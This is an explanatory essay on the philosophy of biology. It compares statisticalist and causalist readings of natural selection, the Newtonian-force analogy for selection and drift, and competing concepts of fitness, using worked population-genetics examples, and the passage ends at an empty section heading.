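# Statisticalist and causalist interpretations of natural selection

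## Selection, drift and the two interpretations

Natural selection occurs when organisms differ in heritable ways that affect how many offspring they leave, and the features of the more successful organisms become more common in later generations. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace announced the idea in 1858, and Darwin developed it at length in *On the Origin of Species* the following year. Philosophers of biology disagree over what the term "natural selection" refers to. Causalists hold that selection is a cause of change in populations. Statisticalists hold that selection, at least as population genetics describes it, is a statistical summary of many separate births and deaths, and that only those births and deaths are causes. The two sides agree on the biology and most of the mathematics but differ over how to interpret them.

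### From Darwin's wolves to trait frequencies

A trait is any feature of an organism, such as leg length or coat colour, and it is heritable if offspring tend to resemble their parents in it. Any population would keep growing if food shortages, predators, disease and the like did not limit it, so only some of the organisms born in each generation reproduce. The introduction to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* includes one of Darwin's own examples, about wolves. A wolf with longer legs runs faster, catches more prey and is less likely to starve. It therefore tends to leave more cubs, which tend to have long legs too, so long legs spread over many generations. In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced this reasoning to three conditions: organisms differ, different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring tend to resemble their parents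 in how well they survive and reproduce.

Biologists call the long-legged wolf fitter. In the loose sense, fitness is an organism's ability to survive and reproduce in its environment. In the equations of population genetics, fitness is a number, the expected growth rate of a type. One dispute between statisticalists and causalists is about how the ability relates to the number.

Darwin's reasoning does not settle how fast long legs will spread. Walsh, Ariew and Matthen (2017) point out in *Four Pillars of Statisticalism* that this depends not only on who survives but also on how inheritance works, when organisms breed, how often genes mutate, who migrates, and how large the population is. Ronald Fisher, Sewall Wright and J. B. S. Haldane built population genetics in the early twentieth century to handle these complications, and their mathematics became the core of the Modern Synthesis. Their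 models divide a population into types and track trait frequency, the share of the population that has a given heritable trait. If 30 wolves out of 120 have long legs, the frequency of long legs is 0.25. A typical model uses the frequencies in one generation and a fitness value for each type to calculate the expected frequencies in the next.

### A worked example

Take a population of 50 organisms of type A and 50 of type B. They reproduce without sex, their offspring always have the parent's type, and each parent breeds once and dies. The A organisms average 2.2 offspring and the B organisms average 1.8. That makes 110 young of type A and 90 of type B, so the expected frequency of A rises from 0.50 to 110/200, or 0.55. In general, if *p* is the present frequency of A, and *w*A and *w*B are the average numbers of offspring, then

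next frequency of A = (*p* × *w*A) / (*p* × *w*A + (1 − *p*) × *w*B)

If the averages hold, the expected frequency rises again in the next generation, to about 0.60. If A started at 0.90, the same advantage would raise its frequency only to about 0.92 in one generation, because few B organisms remain. A constant difference in fitness therefore produces slower change when one type is rare than when the types are evenly mixed.

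Now suppose there is food for only 100 of the young, and that being an A or a B makes no difference to which of them get it. Geneticists usually treat each of the 100 places as a separate draw, as if from a very large pool of young, with a 0.55 chance of going to an A. The frequency of A among the survivors then varies from run to run, with a standard deviation of √(0.55 × 0.45 / 100), or about 0.05. (Drawing exactly 100 from a pool of only 200 would reduce it to about 0.035.) In most runs the frequency is between 0.50 and 0.60, but in about 13 out of 100, the fitter type ends up in the minority. With 10,000 survivors the standard deviation would be 0.005, and this would practically never happen.

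Trait frequencies can depart from what fitness differences would lead us to expect. Philosophers dispute whether drift is this departure or a process that produces it.

### Two readings of the same numbers

Suppose that 58 of the 100 survivors are A organisms, so the frequency of A has risen by 0.08. On the usual accounting, selection is responsible for 0.05 of the rise and drift for the other 0.03.

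A causalist takes "responsible" more or less literally. On this view, something about the population, most obviously the difference in fitness between its two types, caused the expected rise, and on most versions something else caused the extra 0.03. Causalists disagree about what these causes are. Elliott Sober likened them to Newtonian forces. Roberta Millstein describes selection as a process that acts on a whole population, and Robert Brandon counts selection, but not drift, as a force. Alexander Rosenberg and Frédéric Bouchard locate the causes in the abilities of individual organisms.

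A statisticalist reads the same accounting as a comparison of expected and actual change. The 0.05 is the change expected given the averages, and the 0.03 is the difference between that and the actual change. For the statisticalist, neither figure measures a cause of the change. The main defenders of this view are Mohan Matthen, André Ariew, Denis Walsh and Tim Lewens.

Both sides accept that individual births and deaths have causes, such as finding food or being killed by a predator. Walsh and colleagues say that every instance of evolutionary change involves causal events. They use the term Darwinian selection for organisms surviving and reproducing differently because their abilities differ, and they regard this process as causal. Their thesis concerns only what they call Modern Synthesis selection, the change in trait frequencies as a population-genetic model represents it through differences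 in the growth rates of types. They claim that these models describe statistical properties of types and explain why trait frequencies change, but do not identify the causes of the change.

Statisticalists hold that a model can explain a change without citing its causes. Walsh and colleagues grant that one can explain the spread of dark peppered moths in the polluted country around Birmingham without a population-genetic model, by observing that predators took dark moths less often. But that explanation applies only to those moths. A model of types with different growth rates also covers the dark grey squirrels that became common in North America, and any other population with the same statistical make-up, whatever the reason one type grows faster. For statisticalists, this generality is what the model adds. A causalist can agree that the model is general and still ask why a general description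 should not be a description of causes, since physicists also state the law of gravitation without mentioning what the falling bodies consist of.

### How the dispute arose

Sober's book *The Nature of Selection* (1984) gave causalism its classic form, which Pence calls the "received view" in *The Causal Structure of Natural Selection*. On this view, selection is a causal process that drives evolutionary change, and fitness, understood as an organism's propensity to survive and reproduce, gives its direction and strength. An earlier dissenter, the philosopher Marjorie Grene, in 1961 distinguished a purely statistical "genetical selection" from Darwin's selection, which she took to be causal, but she did not think the statistical kind explained anything.

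Two papers of 2002 turned the dissent into a position. Matthen and Ariew (2002), in *Two Ways of Thinking about Fitness and Natural Selection*, attacked the comparison with forces and concluded that selection is "the mathematical aggregate of growth taking place at different rates". Walsh, Lewens and Ariew (2002), in *The Trials of Life*, argued that explanations by selection and drift appeal to the statistical structure of populations and don't mention the causes at work below that level. Causalists replied over the next several years, in papers by Christopher Stephens, Kenneth Reisman and Patrick Forber, Millstein, and Lawrence Shapiro and Sober, among others. The statisticalists answered, but their arguments were spread across many articles by different combinations of authors. Walsh, Ariew and Matthen (2017) tried to state the common core.

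"Four Pillars of Statisticalism", by Walsh, Ariew and Matthen, sets out four commitments of the statisticalist view. The first is that selection is a higher-order effect, meaning a change in a whole that follows by definition or arithmetic from what happens to its parts. The second is that the fitness of a trait cannot be defined in terms of the properties of the individual organisms that have it. The third is that the models apply to anything with types that grow at different rates, including competing investment portfolios. The fourth is that a population undergoes selection or drift only relative to a chosen model. Sober pointed out to them that many causalists accept some of the four. They replied that only statisticalism is consistent with all of them, so an opponent has to reject at least one.

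Pence, who has defended causalism, calls the discussion stagnant and suspects that the participants have partly been talking past one another.

### What it would take for the theory to be causal

Otsuka (2016), in *A critical review of the statisticalist debate*, gives one reason this might have happened. People who ask whether evolutionary theory is causal may be asking about its assumptions, its application or its explanations.

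A theory is causal in its assumptions if its equations can be derived only by assuming that some things cause others. The rule that took A from 0.50 to 0.55 requires no such assumption, only counting offspring and dividing, and statisticalists regard the central theorems of population genetics as the same kind of mathematics. Otsuka replies that counting alone can describe a change but cannot predict one, and that the equations biologists use for prediction follow from models in which genes affect traits and traits affect numbers of offspring. He admits this shows only that causal assumptions are sufficient for deriving the equations, not that they are necessary.

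A theory is causal in its application if a biologist has to learn something about causes before using it on a real population. Statisticalists think the biologist only has to count the offspring of each type and put the averages into the model. Otsuka disagrees, because a trait can be correlated with reproductive success without contributing to it. Suppose the A organisms left more young only because more of them happened to live on good soil. A forecast that carries the figures 2.2 and 1.8 into later generations will then go wrong as soon as the soil is shared out differently, even though the census was accurate. This seems to be a real difficulty for anyone who wants to predict with the models. It bears less directly on the claim that the models themselves, once given the right numbers, contain no causal terms.

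Most of the argument has been about explanations. The question is whether someone who explains the rise of A by citing a difference in fitness has cited a cause, and answering it requires a test for causes. Many causalists rely on interventionism, which the philosopher James Woodward set out in 2003. Roughly, X causes Y if some suitable manipulation of X would change Y or its probability. For example, Otsuka's car-insurance premium depends on the records of thousands of drivers he has never met, but his own record is still a cause of it, because he would have paid less if he had collected fewer tickets. The account also distinguishes causes from correlates. A falling barometer accompanies bad weather but doesn't cause it, because pushing the needle down by hand would not bring rain.

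Reisman and Forber applied this test to population size, and Shapiro and Sober applied it to variation in fitness. In the example above, raising the average of the B organisms from 1.8 to 2.2 eliminates the expected rise of A. If 10,000 young survive instead of 100, out of a correspondingly larger brood, the scatter around the expected frequency falls to a tenth of its previous size. Selection and drift both seem to respond to manipulation, so both seem to have identifiable causes.

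The test works only if the thing manipulated and the thing that changes are distinct. Marrying off a bachelor changes whether he is a bachelor, but the wedding does not cause that change in the way that a speeding ticket causes a higher insurance premium, because being unmarried is part of what "bachelor" means. Otsuka reports that Matthen and Ariew argued in 2009 that the causalists' interventions fail this condition, because a heritable difference in growth rates is already evolution under another description. Otsuka thinks that they get this result only by defining selection as a kind of evolution, and he notes that Fisher began his 1930 book on natural selection by denying that the two are the same.

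The bachelor objection is strongest when the intervention changes the averages themselves, since 0.55 follows from 2.2 and 1.8 by division. It is much weaker when the intervention changes the conditions behind the averages, for instance by releasing a predator that catches B organisms more easily. The predator is plainly a cause of the change in trait frequency, but it causes that change by killing particular organisms, which is where statisticalists have always located the causes. Otsuka accepts this result, because the causes in his own models also belong to individual organisms and their surroundings. Causalists such as Millstein, who hold that selection is a cause at the level of the population, have to show that "selection" refers to something beyond these causes.

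## Selection as a force on a population

In *The Nature of Selection*, Elliott Sober modelled his account of selection on Newtonian mechanics. Selection, mutation, migration and drift act on a population somewhat as gravity and air resistance act on a falling body, and the population's trait frequencies change according to the net effect. Many evolutionary biology textbooks use the word "force" loosely, but Sober thought the resemblance was close enough to show how the whole theory is organised. Much of the early case for statisticalism consisted of arguments against this comparison.

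### The four parts of the analogy

According to Newton's first law, a body with no net force acting on it stays at rest or keeps moving at the same speed in the same direction. Sober's counterpart was the Hardy–Weinberg principle, which the mathematician G. H. Hardy and the physician Wilhelm Weinberg worked out independently in 1908. It concerns organisms that carry two copies of each gene, one from each parent. Suppose a gene has two variants, or alleles, *G* and *g*. In a population of 100, 60 organisms carry two copies of *G* and the other 40 carry two copies of *g*, so the frequency of *G* is 0.6. If they mate at random, each of their young has a 0.36 chance of getting *G* from both parents, a 0.16 chance of getting *g* from both, and a 0.48 chance of getting one of each. The frequency of *G* among the young is then 0.36 plus half of 0.48, which is 0.6 again. In general, allele frequencies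 *p* and *q* = 1 − *p* lead to the proportions *p*², 2*pq* and *q*² after one round of random mating, and these proportions then stay the same.

According to a post on the philosophy blog Rationally Speaking (2012), the Hardy-Weinberg principle holds for a population with no selection, mutation or migration, random mating, and infinite size, which rules out drift. The principle implies that inheritance alone does not make any allele more common, so if one does become more common, something else must be responsible. Sober called the principle a zero-force law for that reason.

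The other three parts of the analogy concern the forces themselves. Source laws describe what gives rise to a force. Newton's law of gravitation is one, because it gives the force between two bodies from their masses and the distance between them. A biological source law would state which features make organisms fitter in which surroundings. Ronald Fisher's explanation of why so many species have about as many males as females comes close to being one. When males are scarce, the average male leaves more offspring than the average female, so parents that tend to have sons have more grandchildren until the sexes are balanced. Most biological examples are narrower, such as the advantage of dark moths on sooty trees.

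Consequence laws describe what a force does once it is present, whatever its source. Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration) applies equally to gravity and to a stretched spring. The counterpart in population genetics is the rule used to calculate type A's rise in frequency from 0.50 to 0.55. The calculation uses the average numbers of offspring, 2.2 and 1.8, but not the reason they differ.

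Finally, forces can combine. Suppose that one in eleven of the young of type A mutates into type B, a far higher rate than in real populations. The 110 young of type A and 90 of type B become 100 of each, and the expected frequency of each type stays at 0.50. Selection and mutation cancel each other, as the upward push of a table cancels the weight of a book on it. On Sober's account, a biologist can therefore explain why a population doesn't change by citing two causes that balance.

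### Change without a force

The Hardy–Weinberg principle assumes an infinite population, but real populations are finite. Suppose both types average 2 offspring, no organism mutates or migrates, and 100 of the young survive at random. The frequency of A will stay at exactly 0.50 in only about 8 runs out of 100. In the others, it changes even though the types do not differ in fitness.

Sober could count drift as the force that moves trait frequencies away from their expected values. Walsh, Lewens and Ariew resisted this by comparing drift to coin tossing. A hundred tosses of a fair coin rarely produce exactly 50 heads, but nobody thinks an extra force pushes the total away from 50. Although many forces act on each coin, the total varies because the number of tosses is limited. Statisticalists think trait frequencies similarly vary because a limited number of organisms survive and reproduce.

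A force also has a direction. Selection in the running example favours A, but drift is as likely to move A's frequency below its expected value as above it, so the direction of drift is unpredictable.

Matthen and Ariew also think it incoherent to say that selection contributed 80% to the evolutionary history of the human eye and drift only 20%, as if the two were separate and opposed forces. The running example shows part of the difficulty. When 58 of the 100 survivors were A organisms, selection accounted for 0.05 of the rise of 0.08 and drift for 0.03, so selection appears to account for about 63% of the change. But if 52 of the survivors had been A organisms, the rise would have been 0.02, made up of 0.05 from selection and −0.03 from drift, and selection's share would have been 250%. If 50 had been A organisms, there would have been no change to divide.

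This does not yet count against treating selection and drift as forces, since percentages also fail for the book on the table. It makes no sense to ask what share of the book's staying still is due to gravity. The more serious problem is how biologists calculate drift. A physicist can calculate gravity and air resistance separately, add them, and compare the sum with how the ball actually falls. If the two disagree, the physicist has missed a force or made a mistake. Biologists, however, get the 0.03 by subtracting the expected change from the actual one, so the two components always add up. A causalist can answer that the models do predict the typical size of drift, 0.05 with 100 survivors and 0.005 with 10,000, and that a biologist can check this over many populations. That is a fair answer for many populations taken together, but it doesn't give a separate figure for drift in a single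 history, such as the evolution of the human eye.

Other objections had nothing to do with drift. Matthen and Ariew doubted that biologists have any general way to combine the advantages that different features give an organism. Long legs help a wolf catch prey and a thick coat helps it survive the winter, but no rule like the addition of forces gives the effect of having both. The order in which forces are added never matters in mechanics, but the order of selection and mutation can. If the mutations in the example above happen to the parents before they breed, instead of to their young, the expected frequency of A is about 0.505, not 0.50. This discrepancy shrinks to almost nothing when both effects are small, as they usually are in nature, so it is a minor flaw in the analogy rather than a refutation.

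### How far the replies go

Christopher Stephens answered the critics in *Selection, Drift, and the "Forces" of Evolution* (2004), arguing that they fail to separate the process of drift from its product. If 50 of each type happen to survive, the proportions don't change, but organisms have still died and survived regardless of type, and that process could easily have had another result. On this view, drift can occur in a population that doesn't change.

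Stephens also argued that drift does have a direction, because it removes variation. The chance that two organisms picked at random, with replacement, are of different types is 2*p*(1 − *p*). If the types are equally fit and no mutation occurs, this chance falls by an average of 1/*N* of its value per generation in an asexual population with *N* survivors. With 100 survivors, it falls by 1% per generation and halves in about 69 generations. Robert Brandon objected that Stephens's prediction leaves open whether A or B will disappear, whereas a force on a body has a specific direction.

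In *Genetic drift as a directional factor*, Ariel Roffé separates several claims that people might be making when they call drift directionless, and rejects the claim that drift can't bias where a population goes from one generation to the next. Drift might do this when a type is rare. If only one organism in 100 is of type A, and both types are equally fit, A has a 37% chance of disappearing in the next generation and only a 26% chance of becoming more common. A fall is therefore more likely than a rise, although A's average frequency stays at 0.01 because A can gain several places but lose only one.

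Pence (2016), in *Is Genetic Drift a Force?*, argues that drift's lack of a predictable direction does not make the force view untenable. Physics offers some support for this, since physicists model a grain of pollen jostled by water molecules by including a random force in its equation of motion, although they cannot predict the force's direction at any moment. The random force represents collisions, however, so a statisticalist will ask for their counterpart in a population, which is births and deaths.

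The most thorough defence of the analogy is by Velasco and Hitchcock (2014), in *Evolutionary and Newtonian Forces*. Critics had claimed that Newtonian forces, unlike evolutionary forces, can exist in isolation, have source laws, combine causally in a straightforward way, and serve as intermediate causes. Velasco and Hitchcock reply that each criticism rests on a misunderstanding of Newtonian forces. They conclude that selection resembles friction and elastic forces more than gravitation. A summary of the paper on the blog Philosomama (2014) adds that mutation and migration are closer to gravitation.

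Friction shows why the critics' standard may be too high. It cannot be considered alone, because pressing down on a block changes the friction between the block and the table as well as adding a force of its own. No simple formula covers all materials either, and engineers usually have to measure the friction between two surfaces, much as biologists count offspring to find out how much fitter one type is than another. If friction is nevertheless a force, then the lack of a universal law of fitness cannot disqualify selection.

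However, the comparison may help statisticalists too. Friction is the large-scale result of many electrical interactions between molecules, and someone who knew all of those interactions would not need to add friction to the list. A statisticalist could say the same about selection and the lives of individual organisms. Causalists would reply that friction heats brakes and wears out tyres, and that a more detailed account doesn't make those statements false. The disagreement would then be about whether large-scale causes are real causes, which the force analogy alone can't resolve.

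### Drift as the default

Brandon accepted that the critics had found a real flaw, but argued in *The Principle of Drift* (2006) that it lay in Sober's choice of first law. Finite populations cannot evolve without drift, whereas selection, mutation and migration may be present or absent. Drift is therefore the default behaviour of evolving populations. On Brandon's principle, a population at equilibrium tends to drift away from it unless a force acts on it. Selection remains a force, and the first law now covers the change without forces that the critics had raised as an objection. Brandon (2010) defends the Newtonian analogy in this amended form in *A non-newtonian newtonian model of evolution*.

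McShea and Brandon (2010), in *The Zero-Force Evolutionary Law*, extend the idea from trait frequencies to diversity and complexity. Their example is a fence whose pickets slowly become different from one another. No force acts on the fence's complexity, and the differences come from "the simple accumulation of accidents". They claim that evolving populations and organisms have the same background tendency to become more diverse and complex. This is compatible with Stephens's claim that drift removes variation, because chance removes variation within a single closed population but makes separate populations, or lineages that keep acquiring new mutations, less and less alike.

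Barrett, Clatterbuck and colleagues (2012), including Sober, reject the law and propose that diversity and complexity do not change when there are no evolutionary causes. In the fence example, a picket becomes different from its neighbours when a branch falls on it or rain rots it. Each change has a cause, although nothing acts on the diversity of the fence as a whole. Whether the fence is free of forces therefore depends on whether these accidents count as forces.

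Pence also rejects the argument that drift is not a force because it is unavoidable. Gravity is the standard example of a Newtonian force, and it is unavoidable too, because two bodies with mass always attract each other.

In *Explanation and the Evolutionary First Law(s)* (2015), Devin Gouvêa argues that the Hardy–Weinberg principle and the zero-force evolutionary law are both legitimate. Anyone drawing the analogy must first decide which processes are background conditions and which are special forces, and the two laws follow from different decisions. Each is useful for explaining different things. This seems right mathematically, because every calculation in the running example gives the same result under either law. When general relativity made free fall the default state, and so stopped treating gravity as a force, physicists also gained new predictions to test. Replacing one biological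 first law with the other brings no comparable predictions, which suggests that the choice is about how best to present the theory. If so, biologists may not be able to settle whether drift is a force by studying populations.

### Whether either can dominate

Biologists routinely compare the strength of selection and drift using the product *Ns*, where *N* is the number of organisms and *s* is the proportional advantage of the fitter type. They say that selection dominates when *Ns* is well above some threshold, such as ½, and that drift dominates when it is well below. Hayley Clatterbuck, Sober and Richard Lewontin criticized this practice in *Selection Never Dominates Drift (Nor Vice Versa)* (2013). They accept that selection and drift are both causes of evolution, and that the fitter type is more likely to increase when *Ns* is larger. But they deny that there is any fact about which cause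 is stronger in the evolution of a particular allele in a particular population.

A standard approximation in population genetics helps to show why. If two asexual types begin at equal frequencies in a population of constant size, the fitter one eventually takes over with a probability of about 1/(1 + e^(−*Ns*)). With 100 organisms and an advantage of 0.001, *Ns* is 0.1 and the probability is about 0.52. With an advantage of 0.01 it is about 0.73, and with an advantage of 0.1 it is above 0.9999. The probability rises smoothly, with no threshold at *Ns* = ½, where it is about 0.62. The fitter type has the better chance even when drift supposedly dominates.

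One cannot separate the contributions of *N* and *s* either. A population of 1,000 with an advantage of 0.001 has the same probability, 0.73, as a population of 100 with an advantage of 0.01. Lewontin described a similar case in 1974, in which two men build a wall. If both lay bricks, we can count how many each man laid. If one mixes the mortar while the other lays the bricks, it is absurd to ask how much of the wall each built, although both helped. On this view, selection and drift are like the men in the second case.

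This is close to what Matthen and Ariew said about the human eye. Sober's agreement on that point weakens his own analogy, because the forces on a body are measured in the same units and one can be larger than another. But he and his colleagues reached the conclusion while holding that both factors are causes, so the failure of the 80% and 20% claim isn't by itself evidence for statisticalism.

Brandon and Leonore Fleming reply in *Drift sometimes dominates selection, and vice versa* (2014) that the argument of Clatterbuck, Sober and Lewontin is purely conceptual, relies on unmotivated and overly complex assumptions, and conflicts with what biologists do. They treat evolution as a probabilistic sampling process and drift as deviation from the probabilistic expectation. If 58 of 100 survivors are of type A, one can then compare an expected change of 0.05 with a deviation of 0.03 and conclude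 that selection was larger than drift. This comparison is well defined, but it is between two parts of an outcome, whereas Clatterbuck and her colleagues were asking about the strength of two causes. It isn't obvious that the size of a deviation measures the strength of anything. A statisticalist could accept Brandon and Fleming's definition of drift as it stands.

### Causes that are not forces

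Tim Lewens, who co-wrote *The Trials of Life*, and Otsuka both point out that selection could be a cause without being a force. Forces are special causes that have a direction and a magnitude, add together, and act against a default state described by the first law. Many ordinary causes have few of these properties. Smoking and asbestos both cause lung cancer, and people exposed to both have a higher risk than the sum of the separate risks would suggest. Doctors can know that both are causes without a law describing the lungs' default state or a way to divide one patient's cancer between them.

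The interventionist test for causes does not require a default state either, so Reisman and Forber's argument about population size works whether one regards drift as a force, the default state or neither. Reisman, Forber and Millstein all defend causal views that do not depend on comparing selection to a Newtonian force.

These views expose a gap in the early statisticalist papers. Matthen and Ariew, like Walsh, Lewens and Ariew, presented the choice as one between forces and statistics, but evidence against the force view supports the statistical view only if there is no third option. A causalist who gives up the force analogy also loses Sober's account of what selection is and how to measure its strength. Such a causalist can still accept Sober's suggestion that differences in fitness cause populations to change, but only if fitness can affect births and deaths. Statisticalists deny that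 the fitness in the equations can do so.

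## Fitness as an ability and fitness as a growth rate

Biologists use the word "fitness" for at least three things, and whether fitness can cause births and deaths depends on which one they mean. Vernacular fitness is an organism's ability to survive and reproduce in its environment. Realised fitness is the number of offspring the organism actually leaves. Trait fitness, which Matthen and Ariew call predictive fitness, is the expected growth rate of a trait type relative to its rivals. In the running example, the trait fitnesses of A and B come from their average offspring numbers, 2.2 and 1.8. These averages describe the two types rather than any single organism.

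Two organisms with the same vernacular fitness can differ in realised fitness because of luck. The philosopher Michael Scriven imagined identical twins, one of whom dies in a lightning strike while the other lives to have children. The twins have the same ability to survive and reproduce, and so the same vernacular fitness. It would be odd to explain the difference in their realised fitness by calling the survivor fitter.

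### Breeding early and breeding late

Vernacular and trait fitness can differ even when chance plays no part. Suppose that every organism of type A leaves two offspring at age one and dies, and every organism of type B does the same at age two. All of them have a realised fitness of two. The B organisms might even seem to be the better survivors, since they live twice as long. The table starts with one newborn of each type and counts the living organisms just after each year's births.

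| Years | A founder's line | B founder's line | Frequency of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 0.80 |

After four years, the A founder's line has 16 members and the B founder's line has 4. A's line doubles every year, while B's doubles every two years, a growth factor of about 1.41 a year. The whole difference comes from timing, since the A founder already has four grandchildren when the B founder has its two young.

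Whether early breeding helps depends on whether the population is growing. Suppose food is so short that organisms of both types average only half an offspring each, at the same ages as before. After four years, 1,600 newborn A organisms will have about 100 living descendants, and 1,600 newborn B organisms will have about 400. When each generation is smaller than the last, the type with longer generations shrinks more slowly.

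Walsh and colleagues cite age at reproduction, population size and population growth as reasons to deny that trait fitness is the average vernacular fitness of the organisms with the trait. The example above supports them if vernacular fitness means expected lifetime offspring. But breeding at age one is also an ability of an organism, and anyone who knows when the organisms of each type breed and how many young they have can calculate both growth rates. So the example shows that averaging expected lifetime offspring is the wrong way to get growth rates from abilities, but it leaves open whether a better way exists.

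### The charge of tautology

The philosopher Herbert Spencer coined the phrase "survival of the fittest" in 1864. Critics of Darwin's theory have long objected that if the fittest organisms are simply those that leave the most offspring, the principle is trivial. It would be true whatever the world is like, so it could not explain why, for example, wolves have long legs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* points out that biologists have often invited this objection. C. H. Waddington, for example, wrote in 1968 that the fittest individuals are those "most effective in leaving gametes to the next generation".

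The objection depends on equating fitness with realised fitness. Brandon in 1978, and Susan Mills and John Beatty in 1979, proposed instead that fitness is a propensity, a tendency that something has because of its make-up and circumstances but may never display. Just as a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it, an organism can be disposed to have many offspring and die childless. On one version of this definition, organism *x* is fitter than organism *y* in a given environment if *x* has a better than even chance of leaving more offspring than *y*. Scriven's twins are then equally fit. Since a fitter organism sometimes leaves fewer offspring than a less fit one, fitness is no longer the same thing as the outcome it is supposed to explain.

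*Fitness as a Function* objects that a propensity to dissolve "hardly explains dissolving in any interesting sense", and at best points towards an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies, on behalf of the propensity view, that we also define "magnetic" by its effects, yet a thing's magnetism explains why iron filings stick to it, because the property rests on the metal's molecular structure. This seems a fair answer, but a limited one. If we say that long-legged wolves left more cubs because they were fitter, we claim that something about the wolves and their surroundings, rather than chance, accounts for the result, but we don't identify what it was.

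However, this definition does not make the principle empirical. If "fitter" means "likely to leave more offspring", then "fitter organisms will probably leave more offspring" is true by definition. Sober accepts that such principles may be necessary truths but holds that they can still explain evolutionary change. Biologists can test the theory's more specific claims, such as that long legs improve a wolf's chances where the prey is fast and that cubs inherit long legs. The charge of tautology therefore does little to undermine the theory, even if it is correct about the slogan.

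Defining the propensity exactly turned out to be harder. A bird that lays many eggs may have more chicks than its neighbours and lose them all, because there isn't enough food to go round. It has a good chance of leaving more immediate offspring and a poor chance of leaving grandchildren. The definition also counts A and B in the table as equally fit, since neither is ever likely to leave more offspring than the other. In 1990 Brandon offered a more flexible formula:

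fitness = expected number of offspring − *f*(*E*, σ²)

Here *f* is a correction that depends on the environment *E* and on the variance in offspring number, σ². Brandon said that biologists could work out the form of *f* only after studying the particular case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that this is more a family of ways of measuring fitness than a definition, and that the list of corrections may have no end, because organisms keep evolving new strategies against one another.

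### From abilities to a number

Matthen and Ariew argue that no such formula could do what causalists want. They take vernacular fitness to be only comparative. Fisher's argument about the sexes, for example, shows that parents do better by having sons when males are scarce, but it does not show whether having sons matters more than caring for the young. They therefore doubt that the advantages of different features add up to a total. They compare the difficulty with a problem the philosopher Donald Davidson raised about practical decisions. Being sleepy is a reason not to brush your teeth and wanting healthy teeth is a reason to brush them, but there is no systematic way of combining the two.

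Population geneticists therefore don't calculate growth rates from abilities. They count offspring and estimate the rates from the counts.

A complete account of which organisms survive would not determine the growth rates, because these also depend on inheritance. Matthen and Ariew consider an extreme case in which almost every organism with two copies of *G* or two copies of *g* dies at conception, while most of those with one of each survive. If the organisms reproduced asexually, the mixed type would soon take over. With sexual reproduction, a quarter of the offspring of two mixed parents have two copies of *G* and another quarter two copies of *g*, so the unfit types reappear in every generation. If inheritance blended the parents' characteristics, the whole population would settle on some viable intermediate. The same differences in survival produce three different outcomes. A causalist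 can accept this, since the effect of a cause often depends on background conditions, but it means that a growth rate cannot be a measure of ability alone.

Matthen and Ariew conclude that trait fitness measures evolutionary change and doesn't cause it. They compare it to the expected rate of return on an investment, which does not cause the investment's growth because "it just is its growth, numerically estimated and projected into the future". An economist would explain the growth by citing profits, dividends and prospects. Treating the expected return as a propensity to grow changes little, in their view, because the economist would explain the propensity the same way.

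The comparison makes a persuasive case that a growth rate is not itself a cause, since a fund does not grow because its growth rate is 6%. But profits do make an investment grow, and a company's ability to earn them corresponds to vernacular fitness, so vernacular fitness could still be a cause of growth. Matthen and Ariew try to rule this out by arguing that a growth rate reflects competitive advantage together with inheritance and every other relevant factor, and that the amount due to advantage cannot be separated out. They therefore call the distinction between vernacular and predictive fitness "unmotivated". But they concede that values of predictive fitness "may thus be considered probabilistic causes", though not causes in the sense in which a fundamental physical process has causes. So their 2002 claim was narrower than a denial that fitness makes any difference to what happens.

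### Ecological fitness

Bouchard and Rosenberg replied in 2004 that biologists can compare abilities without assigning them numbers. In their account, known as ecological fitness, one organism is fitter than another if its traits more fully solve the "design problems" set by the environment, such as finding food or escaping predators. Their principle of natural selection compares organisms two at a time: if *a* is fitter than *b* in an environment, then *a* will probably have more offspring than *b*. Because "fitter" is not defined by offspring here, the principle is a substantive claim about the world.

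The design problems are hard to identify without referring to offspring. If every problem matters only to the extent that solving it leads to more descendants, the tautology returns. There may also be countless problems, and one organism may solve some of them better than another does and others worse. This is Matthen and Ariew's objection applied to the ranking itself.

The best argument for ecological fitness is that biologists need it to interpret their data. Suppose censuses of past generations suggest that types *a* and *b* leave offspring in a ratio of 7 to 3, but in the latest generation the ratio is 5 to 5. Drift might have caused the change, or the 7 to 3 estimate might have been wrong. Earlier censuses alone can't show which, because drift may also have produced the 7 to 3 ratio. Knowing that type *a* organisms are better at finding food would settle the matter, at least in principle.

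An experimenter can also set up 20 similar populations and see whether *a* gains in most of them, because chance alone is unlikely to make the same type gain every time. This is seldom possible for a single population in the wild, where knowledge of what the organisms can do may be the only independent check. The argument shows that biologists need evidence about abilities, but not that the fitness values in the equations are abilities.

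Bouchard later proposed basing fitness on persistence instead of reproduction, so that one lineage is fitter than another if it has a higher propensity to last for a given time. He was thinking of colonies and communities, such as termites and the fungi that live with them, where it is hard to decide what counts as an offspring. The proposal fits these cases better than it fits ordinary trait frequencies. In the table, both lines are certain to persist as long as there is room for them, yet A rises from half of the population to four-fifths.

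### A scale built from contests

The biologist Günter Wagner showed in 2010 how comparisons between types can yield a number for fitness. His method borrows from measurement theory, the study of when numbers can represent things, and resembles the way economists construct a scale of preference from pairwise choices. The experimenter puts two types together, records the ratio of their numbers before and after a contest, and divides the second ratio by the first. In the running example, the ratio of A to B goes from 50:50 to 110:90, so the result is 1.22, which is also 2.2 divided by 1.8.

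Suppose there are three types, and *X* gains on *Y* by a factor of 1.5 while *Y* gains on *Z* by a factor of 2. If *X* gains on *Z* by a factor of 3, we can assign the values 3, 2 and 1 to *X*, *Y* and *Z*, and the ratio of any two values gives the factor by which one type gains on the other. Values of 30, 20 and 10 would work equally well, because only the ratios matter. If *X* gained on *Z* by any other factor, no three numbers would give all three ratios.

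Some populations cannot be ranked on a single scale of fitness. Among strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, one strain can make a poison that kills a second, the second can outgrow a third whose resistance to the poison slows its growth, and the third can outgrow the poison-maker. None of the three is the fittest. Whether a population has a scale of fitness is thus an empirical question, which makes it hard to dismiss the scale as mere bookkeeping.

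Wagner's construction refutes the claim that comparisons *never* yield a number. The number comes from counting who is left after a contest, which is close to how Matthen and Ariew said geneticists must estimate fitness. The construction doesn't calculate the total in advance from the organisms' separate abilities, which they thought impossible. The number also depends on the length of the contest. With early and late breeders, A's gain on B is a factor of 2 after one or two years and a factor of 4 after three or four.

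### A long-run propensity

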